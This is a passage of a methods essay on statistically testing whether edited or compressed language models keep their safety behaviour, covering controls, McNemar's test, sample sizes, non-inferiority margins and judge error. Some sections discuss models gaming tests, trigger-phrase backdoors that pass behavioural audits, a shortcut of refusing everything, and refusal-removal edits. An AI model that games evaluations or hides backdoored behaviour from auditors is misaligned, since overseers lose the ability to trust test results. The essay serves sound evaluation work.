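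One control is a model that the tester has deliberately changed. If the test can't detect that change, a pass is no evidence that another model is unchanged. Richter and colleagues gradually removed the safety training from their three models and saved ten stages of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of the smallest changes within 2,000 responses, and it needed fewer responses to detect larger ones. Small changes make better controls because almost any test would detect a model that complies with every request.

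This control doesn't always require an edit. For sycophancy, the tester can use a system prompt to instruct the original model to agree with the user. The model should then give way to users more often, and the tester can check whether the scores reflect the difference.

### An invented example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model to sound warmer. It measures the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on the original's responses, and accepts a mean of at most 0.05 nats per token on ordinary requests. The known-changed model is the original with system-prompt instructions to help with everything and agree with the user. The figures below are invented.

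| Prompts and outcome counted | Mean divergence | 95th percentile | Original | Second run | Random edit | Known change | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests: unhelpful answer | 0.02 | 0.06 | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Harmful requests: usable help | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3% | 3% | 4% | 22% | 4% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful: refusal | 0.03 | 0.10 | 12% | 11% | 12% | 3% | 11% |
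| Questions with popular false answers: false claim | 0.03 | 0.25 | 20% | 21% | 21% | 32% | 29% |
| Users pressing a wrong answer: model gives way | 0.09 | 0.80 | 15% | 14% | 16% | 58% | 41% |

The fine-tuned model passes on ordinary requests, with a mean divergence of 0.02. But the model known to have changed also scores almost the same as the original on these requests, so they can't reveal the shifts that matter here. The harmful requests clearly reveal the known change but show hardly any difference for the fine-tuned model, which is some evidence that its refusals are intact.

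The last two rows show the edit's effects. The fine-tuned model makes false claims on 29% of the questions, compared with 20–21% for the original, and gives way to 41% of users instead of 14–15%. The random edit has neither effect, so general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. On questions with popular false answers, the mean divergence is only 0.03, which is within the company's limit. The 95th percentile of 0.25 is a warning, but the count of false claims shows the harm. The significance of the nine-point rise depends on the number of prompts and the reliability of the judge.

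### When the test becomes a target

Developers could optimise their models for any public test, just as people who edit models now select edits for low KL divergence. The GPT-4o update shows that this can happen without any intention to cheat. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial before release also measured similar ratings. The update was therefore likely to do well in the trial whether or not it served users better.

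Repeated testing creates a similar problem even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a harmful edit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A developer who tries 20 such edits, with independent results, has a 64% chance that at least one passes. The reviewer needs to know how many versions the developer tested, and should run the final comparison only once, on prompts that weren't used to choose the edit.

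A reviewer can publish the kinds of prompts, the scoring rules and the controls, but keep the prompts themselves private and write new ones for each assessment. This is practical if a few hundred prompts are enough, as they were for many of the changes that Richter and colleagues tested.

Optimising for the test is also less harmful if the test measures what the reviewer cares about. A developer who trains a model to keep its correct answers under many kinds of pressure has improved the model. The danger is shortcuts, such as a model refusing every request to score well on the harmful ones. Testing borderline and harmless versions of the same requests would expose that shortcut.

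Hidden prompts offer less protection against a developer who wants to conceal a change. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) describes an altered model that received the same verdict as its base model in two audits of their outputs. The paper therefore proposes also training the model on harmful examples and recording how soon its compliance reaches a set level. Enough of this training breaks the safety behaviour of any small open model, so only the speed is informative. A reviewer could compare the speeds for the original and edited models, but would need access to both models' weights.

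## Sample size, judges and the decision to pass

If an edited model gives 15 false answers to 50 questions and the original gave 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. The same rates on 1,000 questions, 300 false answers against 200, would almost certainly not be due to chance. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many prompts the tester used. The reviewer also needs to know how often the judge mislabels responses, and has to decide before seeing the results how large a change would be acceptable.

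### The same prompts for both models

Some prompts are harder than others, so two models that behave identically may score differently if they answer different prompts. Giving both models the same prompts removes this source of error. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) base their tests for compressed models on prompt-by-prompt comparisons. They point out that standard evaluation software reports each model's uncertainty separately. Combining the two as if the scores were independent overstates the uncertainty of the difference.

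Suppose both models are right half the time, and their results differ on 10% of *N* prompts. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the variance of their difference is 0.5/*N*. If the tester compares the results prompt by prompt, it is 0.1/*N*. Ignoring the pairing therefore loses as much precision as discarding four fifths of the prompts.

McNemar's test uses only the flips. If the edit has no overall effect, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The test computes how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method and an older one get different results on nine problems, and the new method solves eight of them. The probability of at most one tail in nine tosses is (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 0.0195. Doubling this to allow for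 an uneven split in either direction gives 0.039.

Among the Qwen model's 790 free answers, 115 flips were towards falsehood and 20 towards truth, a net change of 95 answers, or 12.0 percentage points. A fair coin would split 135 tosses this unevenly with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. To find the uncertainty of the change itself, let *f* be the share of prompts that flip and *d* the net change:

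$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{f-d^2}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.171-0.120^2}{790}}\approx 0.014$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 9.3 to 14.8 points.

Suppose 60 answers had flipped in each direction. The average would be unchanged and McNemar's test would detect nothing, even though 120 answers had changed. Dutta and colleagues would treat that many flips as evidence that the model had changed. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nobody has edited the model. They reran Llama 3.1 8B and served it with different software or hardware, which in theory should not affect its answers, but rounding still flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of results. They also found that an 8-bit version of the model flipped 8.7% of results with no detectable loss of accuracy, while an 8-bit cache flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points.

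This is a good argument against using the number of flips to measure lost accuracy. But someone reviewing the model's dispositions may care about flips that cancel, such as when the model now gives more false answers about medicine and fewer about history. The tester should report the flips in each direction, compare their total with the number of flips from rerunning the original model, and check whether they cluster by subject.

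### How many prompts are enough

The required number of prompts depends on both the size of the shift and the share of prompts that flip. Rearranging the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for their test's power, and using a two-sided test, gives approximately

$$N=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,f}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the net shift the tester wants to detect. At 5% significance, the first *z* is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size, the second is 0.84. If 10% of prompts flip, detecting a net shift of 3 points takes about 870 prompts. Halving the shift to 1.5 points quadruples the number to about 3,500. An effect as large as the one on the Qwen model's free answers would need only about 90.

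More flips make a given shift harder to detect, because flips in opposite directions cancel out but still add noise. The tester usually doesn't know in advance what share of prompts will flip and has to estimate it from a small pilot. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten different requests, because a model that answers one wording will probably answer the others.

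Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping prompts that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 exam questions, using some random sampling, and found 5,604 questions on which its score never changed. The remaining questions accounted for 86% of the flips caused by a 4-bit version and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

Dropping prompts on which the original model always responds the same way is risky for safety tests. These prompts include the plainly dangerous requests it always refuses, where a reversal would matter most. Dropping them also inflates the measured change. If half the prompts never flip and the tester removes them, a 3-point shift on the full set becomes a 6-point shift on the remaining prompts.

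### Acts too rare to appear in the test

For a rare act, such as inserting a security flaw into code, the tester may see no cases. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the tester sees none in 300 trials, the upper limit is about 1%.

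A model that commits the act once in 1,000 responses would pass such a test with no events 74% of the time. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without an event. These trials have to cover the situations of interest, since 30,000 responses to one prompt would bound the risk only for that prompt.

Shi and colleagues, for example, found that their edited 320-billion-parameter model refused none of 250 harmless prompts, and they give an upper limit of 1.5% on the true refusal rate. The rule of three gives 1.2% because it uses a one-sided 95% limit, while their interval is two-sided. They avoided the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, because resampling 250 zeros can only produce more zeros and would have given an interval from 0% to 0%.

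### A margin fixed in advance

Shi and colleagues also tested whether removing refusals had damaged their model's knowledge. On 300 MMLU questions, the edit turned ten right answers into wrong ones and seven wrong answers into right ones. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.63, so the net fall of 1.0 point is not statistically significant. But the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.7, and Shi and colleagues say they can't rule out a loss that large. At this rate of flips, a 300-question test would miss a real 3-point fall about four times in ten.

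"No significant difference" can mean that the models are alike or that the test was too small to detect a difference. If a reviewer accepts this result as grounds for release, a developer can improve the chance of approval by testing fewer prompts.

In a non-inferiority test, the reviewer first sets a margin, which is the largest worsening they would accept. The tester assumes that the edited model has worsened by at least that much, and passes it only if the data rule this out. To check this, the tester computes a 90% interval for the worsening and sees whether its upper end is below the margin. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so a model whose true worsening equals the margin passes only about 5% of the time.

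The 90% interval for the MMLU result runs from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 3.3. The model would pass with a margin of 5 points but not 2. Anyone who sees the data first can choose a margin that gives the answer they want, so the reviewer has to set the margin beforehand.

A narrower margin requires more prompts. If the edit has no net effect but flips the result on 10% of prompts, a test with 80% power needs about 690 prompts for a margin of 3 percentage points and about 6,200 for a margin of 1 point.

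The developer benefits from a wide margin, so whoever is accountable for the harm should set it. That may be the reviewer, the organisation deploying the model or a regulator. The margin is easier to judge when converted into cases. If a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of 1 percentage point allows up to 1,000 more harmful responses a month. The original rate matters too. A margin of 3 points may be reasonable for a model that gives false answers to 20% of hard questions, but the same margin would allow a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests to quadruple from 1% to 4%.

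Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, fixed a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before the main run. The margin matched the precision of a pilot study and was smaller than any difference the judge had described as noticeable. Basing the margin on what the test could measure is sensible for text quality, but a safety margin has to be based on how much harm is tolerable, even if testing to that margin takes far more prompts.

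### Several dispositions at once

A tester who checks ten dispositions at 5% significance has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a change in any one disposition counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.5%. Detecting a 3-point shift when 10% of prompts flip then takes about 1,480 prompts per disposition instead of 870.

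Holm's method, which Young used, gives the same protection as Bonferroni and detects more changes. The tester sorts the results from smallest probability to largest. With five tests, the smallest has to be below 5%/5, the next below 5%/4, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Suppose the probabilities are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. The tester would report the first two as changes under Holm's method, but only the first under Bonferroni.

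These corrections limit false alarms, but the risk in a non-inferiority test is passing a harmful model. If the model has to pass on every disposition, the tester doesn't need a correction for that risk, because a model that has worsened too much on one disposition has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that disposition. However, requiring a pass on every disposition also makes good models more likely to fail. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all, so each test needs more prompts.

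Pooling the dispositions into one test would require fewer prompts, but an average can hide a large change in one of them. Kübler and colleagues address this by combining three tests. One pools all tasks, one measures the largest drop on any single task, and one combines the probabilities from the separate tasks.

They report a loss if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. This matters for their claim that the tests can detect a loss of 0.3 points. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-bit cache, the three p-values were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, and none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. The evidence for the 0.79-point loss on the smaller model is much stronger, with a pooled p-value of about 0.002%.

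### A judge that the edit disturbs

All these calculations assume the judge's labels are correct. Suppose a judge labels 95% of refusals correctly and mislabels 5% of other responses as refusals. If an edit lowers the true refusal rate from 80% to 70%, the measured rate falls from 77% to 68%. The measured drop is 9 percentage points instead of 10, but the comparison is still useful because the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both models.

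An edit can also change how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the edited model adds disclaimers to its compliant answers, and the judge now mislabels 20% of them as refusals. The measured refusal rate becomes 72.5%, so a real fall of 10 points is measured as a fall of 4.5.

Young's results suggest that this happens with keyword matching. To compare two judges, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

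$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of responses on which the judges agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Keyword matching and the automatic judge agreed on 92% of the original models' responses, against 70% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.73. For the larger edited models, they agreed on 72%, against 53% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.40.

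Kappa can be low even when judges agree on almost every response, if one label is rare. For example, if two judges each label 1% of responses as refusals but never the same ones, they agree on 98% of responses and kappa is still slightly below zero. Label rarity doesn't explain Young's result, because the edited models' pooled labels were more evenly split between refusal and compliance than the originals', and raw agreement fell too.

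The reported refusal rate can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. On eight edited models published by others, keyword matching counted 22.9% of the responses to harmful prompts as refusals, while the automatic judge counted 6.4%. When only the first 100 tokens were read, the two methods gave similar average rates across Young's own edited models, but on individual models they still differed by an average of 7 percentage points, with neither method consistently higher. A reviewer assessing one model can't rely on these differences averaging out.

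Two language-model judges agreed much better in Young's study, with a kappa of 0.82. But judges with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. In earlier work that Young cites, the main judge reached a kappa of 0.61 against human labels, and keyword matching reached 0.37.

Neither the judge nor the people who check its labels should know which model wrote a response. Shi and colleagues used a blind judge from a different model family. They also show why the labels need careful definitions. Of the original model's replies to 100 harmless prompts, 21 reached the length limit before finishing. Counting everything except compliance as refusal would have given a false-refusal rate of 26%, although the model refused only five prompts.

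Human checks are most useful on the flips, because McNemar's test uses only those. In the Qwen experiment, a person could check every flip by reading 270 responses. The tester should also check both models' responses to a random sample of the other prompts, to look for flips the judge missed. The tester should report the judge's error rates separately for the original and edited models, since a single overall rate would hide the problem in Young's data.

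### Calibrating the comparison

Kaplan applied several of these ideas to methods that make models cheaper to run. For each of 220 prompts, the original model wrote two responses and each altered version wrote one. A language-model judge rated each response on its own, from 1 to 7, without knowing which version wrote it. An altered version's score was its rating minus the average rating of the original model's two responses.

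As a control, Kaplan compared the original model's two responses with each other. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. Kaplan also tested a method of generating text in which a smaller model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. In theory, this leaves the output distribution unchanged, so a difference would indicate a software fault. During development, this control exposed two such faults. To check that the test could detect real losses, Kaplan ran it on two versions with known losses. It detected both, although the losses were about twice as large as Kaplan had predicted.

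Under Kaplan's rule, a version is equivalent to the original if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within 0.3 points of zero. Across all prompts, a 4-bit version met this standard, with a difference of 0.01 points. A 3-bit version was 0.70 points worse than the original.

Results for single subjects were less certain. On Chinese text, the estimate for the 4-bit version was −0.16 points, with a 90% interval extending to about −0.38. By the study's own rule this result was undetermined, although Kaplan describes the version as indistinguishable from the original at a precision of 0.3 points. On difficult maths and programming problems, even the comparison between the original's two responses was undetermined, at −0.33 points, so an undetermined result is not evidence of harm either.

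Most of the random variation came from the model. Rating the same text twice gave nearly the same score, whereas a new response to the same prompt often scored differently. The judge contributed only 8% to 12% of the variance in the comparisons, so using more prompts would improve precision more than using a steadier judge. The judge could still make systematic errors. A second judge scored responses 0.36 points lower on average, more than the margin, so the same judge has to rate both models. Kaplan read 32 responses and disputed none of the ratings, which by the rule of three means that up to about 9% of ratings could still be disputable.

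Kaplan also measured divergence for the 3-bit Qwen model, using the overlap between its next-token probabilities and the original's. The overlap was lower on English prose than on the difficult problems, but quality fell less on prose, by 0.46 points compared with 1.11. Across individual responses, overlap had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the change in quality. Kaplan explains that alternative words in prose are often interchangeable, while a different token in a calculation is often a wrong number.

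The study is a first draft by one author. It covers two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measures quality rather than refusal or honesty. Its design would also work for those two, though a refusal rate would need a different scale and its own margin.

### One released model or a method

Running the same editing procedure twice can produce quite different models. Young repeated ten searches with a second random seed, and the refusal rate changed significantly every time. The median change was 9.4 percentage points and the largest was 25.2.

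This variation matters for claims about a method. Suppose a developer says that an editing procedure preserves refusals and plans to apply it to every future release. One good result could be luck, and testing the same edited model on more prompts won't rule that out. The developer has to repeat the whole procedure with several seeds. Young estimates a standard deviation of 9.2 points between runs, so the average of five runs would have a standard error of about 4 points from this variation alone.

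Reviewing one finished model is simpler because its weights are fixed. One edited Qwen3.5-4B refused 18.9% of 972 harmful prompts, with a 95% interval from 16.6% to 21.5%. That interval needs to include variation between prompts and, if the application samples its responses, between responses. In Kaplan's study, the unedited Qwen model got the same outcome twice on only 31 of 40 difficult problems. The reviewer's interval doesn't need to include variation between seeds, since users will never encounter the models that other seeds would have produced.

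The result applies only to the file and software the tester used. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 39 points of accuracy in one program but far less in a spot check in another. They attribute the difference to a software bug. The reviewer should therefore have the tester use the exact file and serving software intended for release.

### Pass, fail or not enough evidence

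Once the reviewer has fixed the margins, the prompts and the judge, the 90% interval for the worsening on each disposition leads to one of three decisions:

- Pass if the whole interval is below the margin for every disposition.
- Fail if the whole interval is above the margin for any disposition, after a correction for the number of dispositions.
- Otherwise, there is not enough evidence.

A model can pass even if it is significantly worse than the original, as long as the tester has shown that the change is smaller than the margin. The table applies this rule separately to four comparisons, with a margin of 3 points. The second and fourth comparisons are invented.

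| Comparison | Estimated worsening (points) | 90% interval (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model's false answers, 790 questions | 12.0 | 9.7 to 14.3 | Fail |
| 60 flips each way, 790 questions | 0.0 | −2.3 to 2.3 | Pass |
| 320-billion-parameter model on MMLU, 300 questions | 1.0 | −1.3 to 3.3 | Not enough evidence |
| The same flip rates, 900 questions | 1.0 | −0.3 to 2.3 | Pass |

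The Qwen model's failure depends on the judges' labels. Random labelling errors would tend to produce flips in both directions, so they can't easily explain a split of 115 to 20. Errors that became more common after the edit could explain part of the split, and checking the flips by hand would show how much. The hypothetical case with 60 flips each way passes because the rule applies to the average. A reviewer who also cares about consistency on individual prompts needs a separate limit on the number of flips.

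Rare, serious acts need their own rule because even a 1-point margin would be far too wide. The reviewer can set a maximum acceptable rate and require enough event-free trials to bring the upper limit on the estimated rate below it.

If there is not enough evidence, the model should not be released based on that test. The tester can add prompts, but checking the result after every batch and stopping at the first pass gives a harmful model several chances to pass by luck. The tester should fix the final number of prompts in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks, as Richter and colleagues did to detect changes.
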